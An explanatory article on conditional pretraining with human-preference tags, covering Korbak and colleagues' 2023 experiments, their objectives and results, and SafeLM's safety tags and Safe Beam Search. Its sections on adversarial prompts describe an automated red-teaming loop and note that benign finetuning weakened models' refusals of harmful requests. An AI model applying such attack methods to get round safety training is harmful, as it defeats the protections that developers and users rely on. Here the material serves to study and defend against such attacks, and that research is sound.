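# Conditional pretraining on human feedback, and why frontier models are not known to use it

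## What it means to tag pretraining text with human feedback

Conditional pretraining trains a language model on text tagged by how well it fits human preferences. Before training, a program rates each piece of text and puts a token in front of it that means, for instance, "good" or "bad". The model learns what kind of text follows each token, and whoever runs the finished model puts the "good" token in the prompt to get the preferred kind. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) reported in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that this reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten with little loss of general ability.

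Current frontier models, the most capable in existence, do not seem to use the method, though this inference rests on thin public records and could be wrong. Google's PaLM 2 (2023) is a documented partial exception. Korbak and colleagues note that its developers put such tokens in a fraction of the pretraining data.

### From web text to a finished model

A language model starts as a neural network with random parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge body of text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six fully open models, describes a typical case, in which the largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text.

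Midtraining continues the same prediction task on less text, which the developers choose more carefully. For the same model this meant about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, reasoning, code and examples of following instructions. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, though the stage is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than finetuning. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently answer questions or decline requests.

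Post-training supplies those habits. In supervised finetuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning, a program or a second model scores the model's own attempts, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training usually uses much less text than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens for its open models and 100 billion for midtraining, while *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training at 45 billion, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. (The difference in working time is smaller, with about 47 days for the larger base model and 9 for its post-training.) Judgements about how a model should behave therefore tend to enter training after the model has seen nearly all of its text.

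Standard pretraining teaches a model to imitate text by rewarding it for giving that text a high probability, and web text contains a lot that nobody would want from an assistant. If users of a forum often answer a certain kind of post with an insult, a model that gives the insult a low probability will do worse on the training objective than one that gives it a high probability. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of toxic model output, therefore looked for the root cause in web corpora, including the one used to train OpenAI's GPT-2.

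The same pattern occurs with private data and bad code. Models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, including any email addresses or social security numbers in it. They also tend to continue sloppy code with more sloppy code, even when the programmer wants clean code, presumably because that is what follows sloppy code in the corpus. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak's doctoral thesis (2024), argues that the objective itself is at fault, because maximising the likelihood of training text conflicts with people's preferences as long as that text may contain behaviour they do not want. Better training on the same objective makes the model imitate all of the text more closely, including the insults.

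Most developers leave all this to post-training. Korbak and colleagues doubted that would be enough, because earlier experiments had found that large models resist forgetting their training data, and that this resistance increases with size. But they made that argument when post-training was done on a smaller scale. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained on 330 billion tokens in supervised finetuning alone.

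### Scores, tags and conditional probabilities

Conditional pretraining needs a scorer, which is a reward model, classifier or rule that gives a piece of text a numerical score for how well it fits human preferences. Korbak and colleagues used a classifier for toxic comments, a detector for personal data and a checker for the official Python style guide. These are "human feedback" only in a loose sense. People labelled the comments used to train the toxicity classifier, but the style checker applies a written rulebook, and no person rated any of the code. Nobody read through the pretraining corpus in either case. It is too large for people to rate, so the scorer stands in for their judgement.

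The developer then picks a threshold and puts the control token "good" before text that scores at or above it, and "bad" before the rest. A control token is an extra entry in the model's vocabulary that marks a property of the text after it, which can be a whole document or a single sentence.

In symbols, let a text x consist of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Standard pretraining learns p(x), the probability of the text, as a product of next-token predictions:

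p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, wrote down the version with a control code c:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

The model still learns by predicting the next token, with the same kind of loss, but each prediction is also conditioned on the tag. The model therefore has context even for the first token, which an ordinary model predicts without any. To generate text, the developer sets c = good and samples from p(x | good).

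Bayes' rule gives the relation between the two distributions:

p(x | good) = p(x) · p(good | x) / p(good)

With a fixed scorer and threshold, p(good | x) is 1 for text that passes and 0 for text that fails. Conditioning on "good" therefore removes the failing texts and scales up the probability of all the others by the same factor, 1/p(good). If the scorer measures politeness, for example, a mediocre polite paragraph stays as common relative to a brilliant polite one as it was in the corpus. Korbak treats alignment in general as conditioning, with the base model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence.

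When the tags sit inside the text, as they did in the 2023 experiment, the model also learns to predict them. It could then generate a "bad" tag halfway through a document and continue with the kind of text that tag marks. Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the probability of the "bad" token to zero during generation.

### A worked example

For example, a prompt might have 100 equally likely continuations, 20 of them offensive. The scorer correctly flags 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 harmless ones.

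| | Tag "good" | Tag "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Harmless | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

A model from standard pretraining reproduces the whole set, so 20% of its output is offensive. A model that has learned the tags perfectly, with the tag set to "good", draws from the 78 continuations in the first column. Two of these are offensive, which makes about 2.6%. (With the tag set to "bad" the figure is 18 in 22, or 82%.)

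More training or a larger model can bring the rate in the model's output closer to 2.6%, but training doesn't push it lower, because the two missed continuations carry the "good" tag and the model learns them as examples of good text. Misses affect this rate much more than false alarms do. If the scorer made no false alarms but still missed two, the rate would only fall to 2 in 82, or 2.4%. If it missed one instead of two, the rate would halve. False alarms do harm mainly by teaching the model to withhold harmless text when someone asks for "good".

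The floor also depends on the prompt. Suppose an adversary finds a prompt for which 95 of 100 continuations are offensive, and the scorer still flags 90% of offensive text and wrongly flags 5% of harmless text. On average, 9.5 offensive continuations and 4.75 harmless ones then get the "good" tag, so about two thirds of the model's output under that tag is offensive, even if the model has learned its tags perfectly. A low average rate of offensive output on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on adversarial ones.

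An evaluation can miss the floor entirely if it judges a model's samples with the same scorer that tagged the training text, as Korbak and colleagues' evaluations did. In the example above, that evaluation would find no offensive output, because all 78 continuations have already passed the scorer. Such scores measure how well a model has learned the scorer's distinctions. Measuring how far the scorer agrees with people would require human raters or an independent scorer.

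### Forerunners

The tags come from research on controllable text generation. CTRL, the model that Keskar and colleagues built at Salesforce, had 1.63 billion parameters and learned from 140 gigabytes of text with control codes in front. Most codes named the source of a passage, such as Wikipedia, a particular Reddit forum or a web address. Such codes came free with the data and needed no scorer. Product reviews also carried their star ratings, and here CTRL came close to a tag for quality. After "Rating: 5.0" it produced praise for a hair product, and after "Rating: 1.0" a complaint about a flimsy case. But the stars rate the product. A one-star review can be a perfectly good piece of writing, whereas a preference tag has to rate the text itself. (A source tag can still do some of that work: *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found lower toxicity after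 a prompt with Wikipedia's address.)

Conditioning on a score also has a precedent in reinforcement learning. Standard methods predict the reward that an action will bring, whereas *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed giving the agent the desired reward as a command. The agent trains on stretches of its past behaviour, learning to predict its actions from the reward they earned and the time they took. Even behaviour that earned little reward is a correct example of how to obey a command for that amount. After training, one can command a higher reward.

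Chen, Lu and colleagues did this in *Decision Transformer* (2021), using the architecture of a language model. They trained the model on sequences of desired return, state and action, then gave it a high desired return and had it generate actions. In a small demonstration, they trained it only on random walks on a graph, yet it produced shortest paths when they asked for the highest return. Korbak and colleagues describe their own method as the counterpart for text, with a control token in place of the return and a sentence in place of the action.

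Two-valued tags offer less control than the analogy with decision transformers suggests. A decision transformer can be conditioned on a return near or above the highest in its training data, whereas a two-valued tag can only specify text above a threshold. If most of the corpus passes that threshold, the "good" tag means little more than "acceptable".

### Filtering, added text and late tags

Filtering uses the same scorer but discards the low-scoring documents. In the worked example, a perfect model trained on the 78 remaining continuations would also be offensive 2.6% of the time, so the case for tags depends on what a model can learn from the other 22. Korbak and colleagues argued that filtering reduces capability, because good data is scarce, and that a narrower training set can make a model less robust and amplify social biases. A model trained with tags learns from all the documents,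 but anyone who can set the tag can also make it produce low-scoring text.

Results from the forerunner in reinforcement learning are mixed on whether the extra data helps. Chen and colleagues compared their model, the decision transformer, with plain imitation of the best-scoring part of the data, which amounts to filtering. On one simulated walking task with mediocre training data, imitating the best tenth scored 78.8 (100 is expert level) and the decision transformer scored 74.0. On a hopping task, imitation scored 65.9 and the decision transformer 67.6. When data was plentiful, filtering could match or beat the more elaborate methods.

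Another approach leaves the existing text alone and adds desirable text without tags. If the added text worked only by dilution, lowering the harmful share in the example from 20% to 2.6% would take 680 additional harmless continuations. Adding text can be as effective as tagging only if the model generalises from it, so that a few well-chosen documents change behaviour well beyond their share of the corpus.

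Tags can also be added after pretraining. *Quark* (2022) added reward tokens to the vocabulary of an existing language model and put them in front of prompts during finetuning. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a family of such methods, including one that writes the reward score as text and sets it to the maximum for generation. The conditional probability has the same form as in conditional pretraining, but the model has already learned from a whole corpus in which insults were not tagged.

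The line between conditional pretraining and finetuning is not sharp. In part of their study, Korbak and colleagues ran standard pretraining for 50% or 90% of the training data and only then introduced the tags. They called this finetuning and reset the learning rate, as is usual for finetuning. But the tagged text came from the same pretraining corpus, and they noted that even 10% of the budget is far more than finetuning normally gets (they cite 0.1% to 1.6%). The procedure could equally be called conditional pretraining with a late start. They chose it to interpolate between pretraining and finetuning, and in their results adding tags late never worked as well as using them from the beginning.

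## The 2023 experiment that tagged each sentence as good or bad

Korbak and colleagues trained small language models from scratch in six ways and presented a comparison of the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. One way was standard pretraining. The other five, including conditional pretraining, used a scorer's ratings. Every model had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the best amount for a model of that size according to the scaling laws of the time.

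They repeated the comparison on three tasks, each with its own scorer.

| Task | Training text | Scorer | What the scorer reports | Tag "good" if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid offensive text | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | Detoxify, a classifier for toxic comments | Probability that the text is toxic | at most 0.00056 |
| Avoid personal data | The same source | Scrubadub, a detector for personal data | Items found per character | none found |
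| Follow the Python style guide | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | pycodestyle, a style checker | Violations per character | none found |

Detoxify builds on a neural network with 124 million parameters, the same number as the models trained on the text it scored. Detoxify was trained mostly on short comments, so Korbak and colleagues split each document into sentences and scored each one separately. They scored code line by line, although earlier lines can affect whether a line violates the style guide.

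The scorer for personal data matches fixed patterns for items such as email addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers, and also uses a model that recognises the names of people, places and organisations. A sentence about the mayor of Chicago would therefore count as a leak. A model can score well on this task by never naming people, places or organisations, which is a much stronger restriction than protecting privacy.

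### The six training objectives

Let a document x consist of segments s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, which are sentences in ordinary text and lines in code. The scorer gives each segment a reward R(sᵢ), which is the negative of the number in the table. The reward is therefore never positive, and a value nearer zero is better. Training adjusts the model to maximize an objective L over all documents.

For standard pretraining, the objective is the logarithm of the text's probability:

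L(x) = log p(x) = log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The reward does not appear in it, so an insult counts as much as any other sentence of the same length.

Filtering keeps this objective but applies it only to documents whose average reward exceeds a threshold t:

L(x) = log p(x) if the average of R(s₁), …, R(sₙ) is above t, and 0 otherwise

In practice, they threw the other documents away and repeated the remaining ones to keep the number of training tokens equal. They later said they had kept the best-scoring quarter, which meant about four passes over the same text.

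Conditional pretraining puts a control token cᵢ in front of each segment:

L(x) = log p(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₙ, sₙ), with cᵢ = good if R(sᵢ) ≥ t, and cᵢ = bad otherwise

The method is standard pretraining on slightly different text. The published configuration of *hungry_saha*, one of the toxicity models, lists maximum likelihood as the objective and adds two vocabulary entries, which the code calls "aligned" and "misaligned". Once the text has been scored, anyone who can run standard pretraining can use this method.

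Unlikelihood training treats the segments on either side of the threshold in opposite ways:

L(x) = G(x) + α · B(x)

G(x) is the sum of log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) over the segments with rewards above t. B(x) is the sum of log(1 − p(w)) over every token w in the other segments, where p(w) is the probability the model gives that token in its context. This term is about −2.3 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and about −0.01 for one with a probability of 0.01, so the penalty falls mainly on bad text to which the model already gives a high probability. But it applies to every token in those segments, including words like "the" and "you". The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty and was 1 for the two text tasks and 0.01 for code.

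Reward-weighted regression, a method from reinforcement learning, has no threshold. It multiplies each segment's contribution by a weight that rises with its reward:

L(x) = the sum over all i of log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) · exp(R(sᵢ) / β)

The smaller β is, the more the weights differ. In the toxicity runs β was 1, so a sentence with the maximum Detoxify toxicity score still had a weight of e⁻¹, or 37% of the weight of a clean one. For personal data β was 10. If the formula was applied as written, a sentence of 100 characters with one email address had a reward of −0.01 and a weight of 0.999. With these settings the method is very close to standard pretraining, which may be enough to explain why it improved the misalignment score only slightly.

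Advantage-weighted regression replaces the reward in the exponent with the difference between the reward and what the model expected:

L(x) = α · (the sum over all tokens w of log p(w) · exp((R − V(w)) / β)) − (1 − α) · (the sum over all tokens w of (V(w) − R)²)

Here R is the reward of the segment that contains w, and V(w) is an estimate of that reward from the text so far. An extra output of the same network produces this estimate, and the second sum trains it. A polite sentence gets a larger weight in the middle of an ugly argument than in an encyclopedia article, because the estimated reward is lower in the argument.

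### Where the tags went

Earlier work such as CTRL put one code in front of a whole passage. Korbak and colleagues found that tags worked substantially better in front of each sentence or line. One likely reason is that a document-level tag applies the same label to an insult and the harmless paragraphs around it.

In the toxicity task, a sentence got the "good" tag only if Detoxify put its probability of being toxic at 0.056% or less. The researchers later said that only about 5% of sentences, the safest ones, got this tag. The other 95% were tagged "bad", so most text with that tag was ordinary. The share of "good" sentences was probably much higher in the other two tasks, where the tag meant only that the detector had found nothing.

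Tagging kept far more text for training than an equally strict filter would have. If "good" and "bad" sentences were about equally long, the "good" text came to roughly 170 million tokens. A model trained only on that text would have had to repeat it about 20 times to reach 3.32 billion tokens. The tagged model could learn grammar, facts and vocabulary from all 3.32 billion, and needed the "good" text only to learn how the safest sentences differ from the rest.

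About 1% of sentences, chosen at random, had no tag. Korbak and colleagues found that leaving them untagged slightly improved general ability and worsened the misalignment score only negligibly. They think this is because they measured ability by comparison with text from GPT-3, which has no tags and would be unfamiliar to a model trained only on tagged sentences.

To generate text, the researchers gave the model a single "good" tag at the start. On the two text tasks, they set the probability of both tags to zero after that. On code, they blocked only the "bad" tag, let the model produce a "good" tag before each new line, and deleted these tags afterwards. The text tasks therefore differed between training and use, because nearly every training sentence had its own tag, while every generated sentence after the first depended on a tag further back. The low scores suggest that the effect of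 one tag lasts at least for the length of the samples, which was 128 tokens at most.

### Scores on ordinary samples

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt and averaged the scorer's output. On toxicity, this misalignment score was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional pretraining, a reduction by a factor of about 13. These are average probabilities from a classifier, so 0.0141 does not mean that 1.4% of the samples were offensive. Because an average can improve while the worst samples stay the same, they also checked the high end of the distribution, including the expected highest score in 25 samples, and found drops of similar size. Conditional pretraining reduced these high scores more than any other method they tested.

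The scores for conditional pretraining and for filtering were still falling when training stopped, with no clear sign of a plateau. The authors took this to mean that more training text would lower them further. That seems reasonable for a moderate extension, though nothing in the data indicates where the decline would end. Every sentence with a "good" tag had scored 0.00056 or less, while the model's samples averaged 0.0011, about twice that limit. So there was room for the model to learn the tag better. (The comparison is rough, because they scored the training text by sentence and the samples whole.)

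The study used Detoxify both to tag the training sentences and to score the samples, so the comparison favours the conditional model, the only one that had learned from Detoxify's ratings. The true reduction in offensive text is therefore probably smaller than thirteenfold, but the study has no human ratings to show by how much. The problem is much less serious for code, because a style checker's rules come close to defining the style it measures.

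Representing what people want with a single number is harder, and may not be possible. Korbak lists this as an open problem in his thesis, citing two earlier studies in which people comparing model outputs agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. Toxicity, names and code style were convenient targets because an existing program could score them. A scorer for honesty or good judgement would be much less reliable.

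### What it cost in general ability

To measure general ability, Korbak and colleagues first estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They drew 4,096 samples from GPT-3 and computed

D = (1/N) · (the sum over all samples x of log (p_GPT-3(x) / p(x)))

where N is the number of samples and p is the small model's probability. A small model that gives GPT-3's text nearly as much probability as GPT-3 does has a low divergence. For code they used Codex, OpenAI's programming model, in place of GPT-3.

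The authors acknowledge that the measure is biased against every method that uses feedback. GPT-3 was trained with standard pretraining and sometimes produces offensive text. A model that avoids such text gives it a low probability, which increases the divergence from GPT-3 and is scored as a loss of ability.

Even so, conditional pretraining offered the best trade-off. On toxicity, it had both the lowest misalignment score and the lowest divergence of the five feedback methods. On the other two tasks, it was on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other feedback method was better on one measure without being worse on the other. No other method reached the frontier on all three tasks. The main figure's caption calls it strictly optimal on Python style, but this must be a mistake, since the paper reports elsewhere that filtering achieved a lower misalignment score on that task.

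Filtering always ranked first or second on the misalignment score. But on personal data and code, it had the largest capability penalty of all the methods, as measured by divergence.

Benchmark results for ordinary text were similar. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, conditional pretraining did slightly better than standard pretraining for both text tasks. The researchers also finetuned each model on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of tests that includes judging the sentiment of a sentence and whether one sentence follows from another. The average scores were as follows (higher is better):

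| Training method | Toxicity models | Personal data models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional pretraining | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The standard deviations for the first three rows are between about 0.5 and 0.9 points, so the differences between standard and conditional pretraining are within the noise. They come from repeating the finetuning three times and don't include variation between pretraining runs. For comparison, OpenAI's own GPT-2 of this size scored 76.0, and a network with random initial parameters scored 53.4.

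The two regression methods did very badly on toxicity, but this may be partly because of how they were tuned. For those runs, Korbak and colleagues used batches 16 times as large as for conditional pretraining, so the models got about 3,000 updates instead of 50,000 from the same number of tokens. On personal data, all the methods used the smaller batch, and both regression methods came much closer to the rest. The evidence that tags beat reward weighting is therefore weaker than the toxicity results suggest.

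All the feedback methods fell further behind standard pretraining on code than they did on text. The code test was HumanEval, a set of programming problems with test cases, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 10, or one of 100, attempts passed. Only filtering closed the gap, and only with 100 attempts. Conditional pretraining did no better than filtering or either regression method.

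This result has at least two possible explanations. Preferring tidy code may reduce the model's ability to write correct code. Or the tags may have interfered with the test, since the model had learned code with a tag before almost every line, and both tags were blocked after the first one. No experiment in the study separates the two explanations. The measures of ability can also disagree. Filtering appeared to reduce coding ability the most of any method when measured by divergence, but the least when measured by HumanEval with 100 attempts.

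The experiment also measured whether the models had become repetitive, a common side effect of training towards a preference. Conditional pretraining somewhat reduced the variety of words across samples, but the share of distinct words within a sample stayed close to that of standard pretraining. None of the methods caused variety to collapse.

### Prompts from an adversary

Samples without a prompt are an easy test, so the authors automated an attack. Their attacker was InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. It started from a pool of prompts that people had written, and each of ten rounds had the same steps:

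1. Generate 512 responses to each new prompt and give the prompt the average misalignment score of its responses.
2. Draw four prompts from the pool, with a strong preference for high-scoring ones.
3. Show these four to InstructGPT as examples, ask for more text likely to provoke the same failure, and add 20 new sets of suggestions to the pool.

They ran the whole procedure ten times for each model and task. Conditional pretraining and filtering generally resisted the attack best. On toxicity and personal data, the average score over the pool was up to ten times lower for the conditional model than for the standard one, even after the tenth round. But the scores of all the feedback-trained models kept rising from round to round, with no clear plateau. They concluded that none of these models was completely safe against an attacker who can only send prompts and read responses. They had tuned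 the attack's settings to work well against the standard model, which may have slightly lowered the other models' scores.

Unlikelihood training was the exception on toxicity, where it was much more robust than conditional pretraining. The attack's best prompt against the standard model was a string of abuse, and the responses had an average toxicity score of 0.96. The best prompt against the conditional model produced an average of 0.16, and the best against the unlikelihood model, the letter B, produced 0.008. Unlikelihood training kept its advantage on a fixed set of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

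The unlikelihood model for toxicity was robust, but it had very low accuracy on LAMBADA. Its threshold was 0.00078, so training lowered the probability of every token in any sentence with more than a 0.08% chance of being toxic, which must have included a great many harmless sentences. On personal data, unlikelihood training was the least robust method.

Averages over the pool also hide the worst cases. On two of the three tasks, the most effective prompt listed did more damage to the conditional model than to the standard one. The highest score on personal data was 0.058 for the conditional model and 0.036 for the standard model, and on Python style it was 0.71 against 0.41. The prompts that worked on personal data were lists of made-up email addresses, which the model presumably continued with more of them. (The Python scores are harder to interpret because they cover the prompt as well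 as the response.) So a "good" tag lowers the rate of failure over many attacks, but doesn't necessarily limit how bad the response to a single well-chosen prompt can be. When the prompt makes one continuation overwhelmingly likely, a tag at the start of the text may not outweigh it.

### Tags from the start or tags at the end

The result with the clearest consequences for developers is the comparison with finetuning, where the feedback methods took over only after 50% or 90% of the training data. On personal data, the final misalignment scores with tags from the beginning and with the best late starts were these:

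| When feedback began | Tokens with feedback | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| After 50% of training | about 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| After 90% of training | about 330 million | 0.0023 |

The paper has an error in the last row, which Korbak's thesis repeats. It attributes the score of 0.0023 to finetuning on "3.3B tokens", but that is the entire training set. The model had already used 90% of the 3.32 billion tokens, so only about 330 million were left. Elsewhere the paper gives the figure as either 330 million or 300 million.

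The paper's summary of these numbers is also a little generous. It describes feedback during pretraining as "two to three times more effective" than the short finetuning run, but 0.0023 is only about 1.8 times 0.0013. The paper also reports a significant gap on toxicity, and describes the advantage there and elsewhere as "typically dramatically better". The introduction more cautiously describes the results as equal or better.

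The gap was larger under attack. On personal data, the fully tagged model's score took ten rounds of attack to reach the level a finetuned model's score reached after one. Across the tasks, models trained with tags throughout were always more robust than models trained with tags for only the last 330 million tokens, and usually more robust than models trained with tags for only the last half.

In a post about the paper, Korbak and colleagues proposed an explanation: it is easier to learn good behaviour than to forget bad behaviour. They called this the Fresh Start Hypothesis and admit they don't have strong evidence for it. Their main support is earlier research on language models' resistance to forgetting, which they say might not carry over to a case like theirs, where the new training actively works against the old behaviour.

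The experiment fits the hypothesis, but also other explanations. The fully tagged model had twice as much tagged text as one of the finetuned models and ten times as much as the other, so it could have done better because it had more training on tagged text. The paper concludes that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback, which is a different claim from early feedback mattering more than late feedback.

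The short finetuning run had another handicap, because adding two new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary disrupts the model. Korbak and colleagues chose the new tokens' initial values to soften the disruption, but they still observed a notable drop in both alignment and ability over the first 100 million tokens of training. The short run had only about 330 million tokens, so nearly a third of it went into recovering from the change. A developer who reserved the two tokens in the vocabulary from the beginning might avoid some of this disruption.

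The phrase "fresh start" also describes filtering better than tagging. A model trained with tags learns to write insults, because it has to predict the text that follows the "bad" tag, but it never learns to produce them by default. If early tags help, it is probably because the model has kept good and bad text separate throughout training, whereas finetuning has to separate them afterward.

### The missing comparison with reinforcement learning

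All the finetuning in this comparison was supervised, although by 2023 the established way to turn a base model into an assistant also included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Korbak and colleagues tried a version of RLHF with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. They mention only in a footnote that they left these experiments out because the results were not competitive with supervised finetuning.

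Since OpenAI had already used RLHF successfully for InstructGPT, the failure was probably due more to this particular setup than to the method. So the study gives no reason to think conditional pretraining would beat a well-tuned RLHF pipeline. The abstract's claim that feedback during pretraining gives much better results than standard pretraining followed by finetuning with feedback holds for the supervised methods tested in the study.

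In their post, Korbak and colleagues expected feedback in pretraining to need more data than RLHF to produce a usable assistant, but suggested that it could reduce the amount of RLHF needed afterwards. They argued that it would still be worth using for its safety properties. RLHF trains a model towards whatever output the reward model scores highest, which may exploit a flaw in the reward model. A model conditioned on "good" only imitates text that passed a threshold, and training does not reward it for exceeding that threshold. They compare this to quantilization, a proposal in which an agent picks at random among the top few percent of its options instead of always taking the best. The resemblance is quite close on the toxicity task, where about 5% of sentences were marked "good".

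The paper also points out that in conditional pretraining the model has no influence on its own training data, whereas in RLHF it learns from text it has generated itself. These arguments concern how more capable systems might behave, and the paper presents them as hypotheses. Models of 124 million parameters that continue web text are too weak to test them.

### The size of the models

The small scale also limits the other results, because tags from the start could matter more or less in larger models. If larger models retain more of what they learned first, early tags should become more valuable with size. But larger models also learn more from a given amount of finetuning and can follow instructions that a model of this size can't use, which might make early tags unnecessary. Korbak and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed, so the steady improvement with more training text is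 weak evidence about either effect.

None of the models was an assistant, either. The experiment measured how often a model produced offensive text, unprompted or when provoked, but could not test whether it would decline a harmful request. The tagged models were finetuned on GLUE to check whether their abilities had suffered, but their misalignment was not measured again after instruction training or RLHF, because they received neither. A frontier developer would always do such training after pretraining, and would need to know how much of the thirteenfold difference remained afterward.

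## SafeLM: marking unsafe web text during pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues added a safety tag to a model's training text and then instruction-tuned the model, a step the 2023 experiment left out. Their model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, about 14 times the parameters and 180 times the text of the earlier models. The group, based at Carnegie Mellon University, also rewrote unsafe web pages, added examples of refusals, and generated output with a search procedure that uses the tag.

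Benign finetuning, which is further training on harmless data, can weaken a model's safety behaviour. The main result is that after benign finetuning, a conventionally trained model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests (the attack success rate), compared with about 8% for a model trained with the full method. The changes to the text account for about half of the difference, and the tag and the search procedure together account for the rest.

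### Scoring and rewriting the web

The scorer gives each text a whole number from 0 to 5, and a higher number means less safe. The treatment depends on the score:

| Score | Examples from the scoring rules | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children | Kept |
| 1 | Mild profanity, a reference to alcohol | Rewritten |
| 2 | Minor insults, casual financial or medical advice | Rewritten |
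| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content | Rewritten |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, encouragement of self-harm | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |

The rules measure whether a text suits a general audience, not only whether it could help someone do harm. For example, a page of amateur tax advice scores above 0.

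OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages by these rules. To score the rest, the group used two cheaper models, a general language model with 7 billion parameters that received the same rules and a small classifier trained on the sample. Taking the higher of the two scores catches more unsafe text, but a false alarm from either model is enough to mark a harmless page, and the combined scorer did flag too much safe text. Some of the models the group tried and rejected were worse. One gave children's Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity", and another gave an article about motorised sunglasses a 4, partly on the grounds that it suggested self-harm. Human judgement entered mainly through the written rules.

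Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, rewrote pages with scores from 1 to 3 into about 100 billion tokens of podcast scripts, textbook chapters, conversations and similar formats. Its instructions were to keep the ideas, explain why they were sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. In one example, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. The excerpt in the paper explains what lynching was but doesn't mention Duluth or 1920.

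The group rewrote pages with scores of 4 or 5 as dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines, gives a reason and, where possible, suggests an alternative. They then converted such dialogues into articles that teach the same lesson in the style of educational websites, and called these articles moral education data. The dialogues and articles are ordinary text, and a model can learn from them without any tags.

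### A tag at random positions

The tag is a single token that means "potentially unsafe content". Maini and colleagues inserted it at random positions in each unsafe segment, at a rate of 5% of the segment's length, so a 1,000-token segment received about 50 copies. They never put it in safe text. They also tried rates of 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

In a follow-up from the same group, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, describe the insertion as a 5% chance at each position. If the model learns to predict the tag perfectly, then for a text y

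p(tag next | y) ≈ 0.05 · p(unsafe | y)

Ordinary training thus also teaches the model to classify text as safe or unsafe. A tag probability near 0.05 means the text is almost certainly from an unsafe segment, and one near zero means it is almost certainly not.

The absence of a tag is also evidence that text is safe. An unsafe segment has a 0.95ⁿ chance of running for n tokens without a tag, which is about 5% for 60 tokens. A model that had learned this pattern perfectly would therefore treat a long untagged prompt as probably safe and continue it with safe text, so leaving out the tag could work as a weak "good" tag. It is unclear whether a model of this size learns anything so subtle.

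Random placement also means the tag marks a whole segment rather than the harmful part of it. The tag can appear in a harmless opening sentence, well before anything objectionable. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) instead proposes adding safety judgements at regular intervals, where each applies to the text just before it.

### Safe Beam Search

Ordinary decoding picks one token at a time and never looks at the tag's probability. Maini and colleagues therefore modified beam search, a standard procedure that develops several versions of a text in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Their version, Safe Beam Search, starts from the prompt and repeats four steps:

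1. Take each of the k versions so far and extend it with each of its N most probable next tokens.
2. Run the model on every extended version to find the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of these candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Of the remainder, keep the k candidates with the highest probability as text.

When the text is long enough, the procedure returns the most probable version. The tag does not have to appear in the output, because the second step only looks up the tag's probability.

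For example, suppose k is 1, N is 4, and the text so far is "If you have locked your keys in the car, you should". The numbers are invented:

| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability of the tag after it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| smash | 0.40 | 0.030 | Discarded |
| force | 0.25 | 0.020 | Discarded |
| call | 0.20 | 0.004 | Chosen |
| wait | 0.10 | 0.002 | Kept, but less probable than "call" |

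Ordinary decoding would most often continue with "smash". Safe Beam Search first discards the riskier half of the options, "smash" and "force". It then picks "call", even though "wait" has a lower tag probability, because it considers safety only in the first step.

The procedure always discards half of the candidates, however safe or unsafe they are. For a question about baking, all four tag probabilities might be below 0.001, but it would still discard two words, possibly including the best one. It would also keep two words if all four led to harmful text. The search can select a refusal only if the refusal's first word is among the N most probable, so it should work better on a model that has already learned to refuse.

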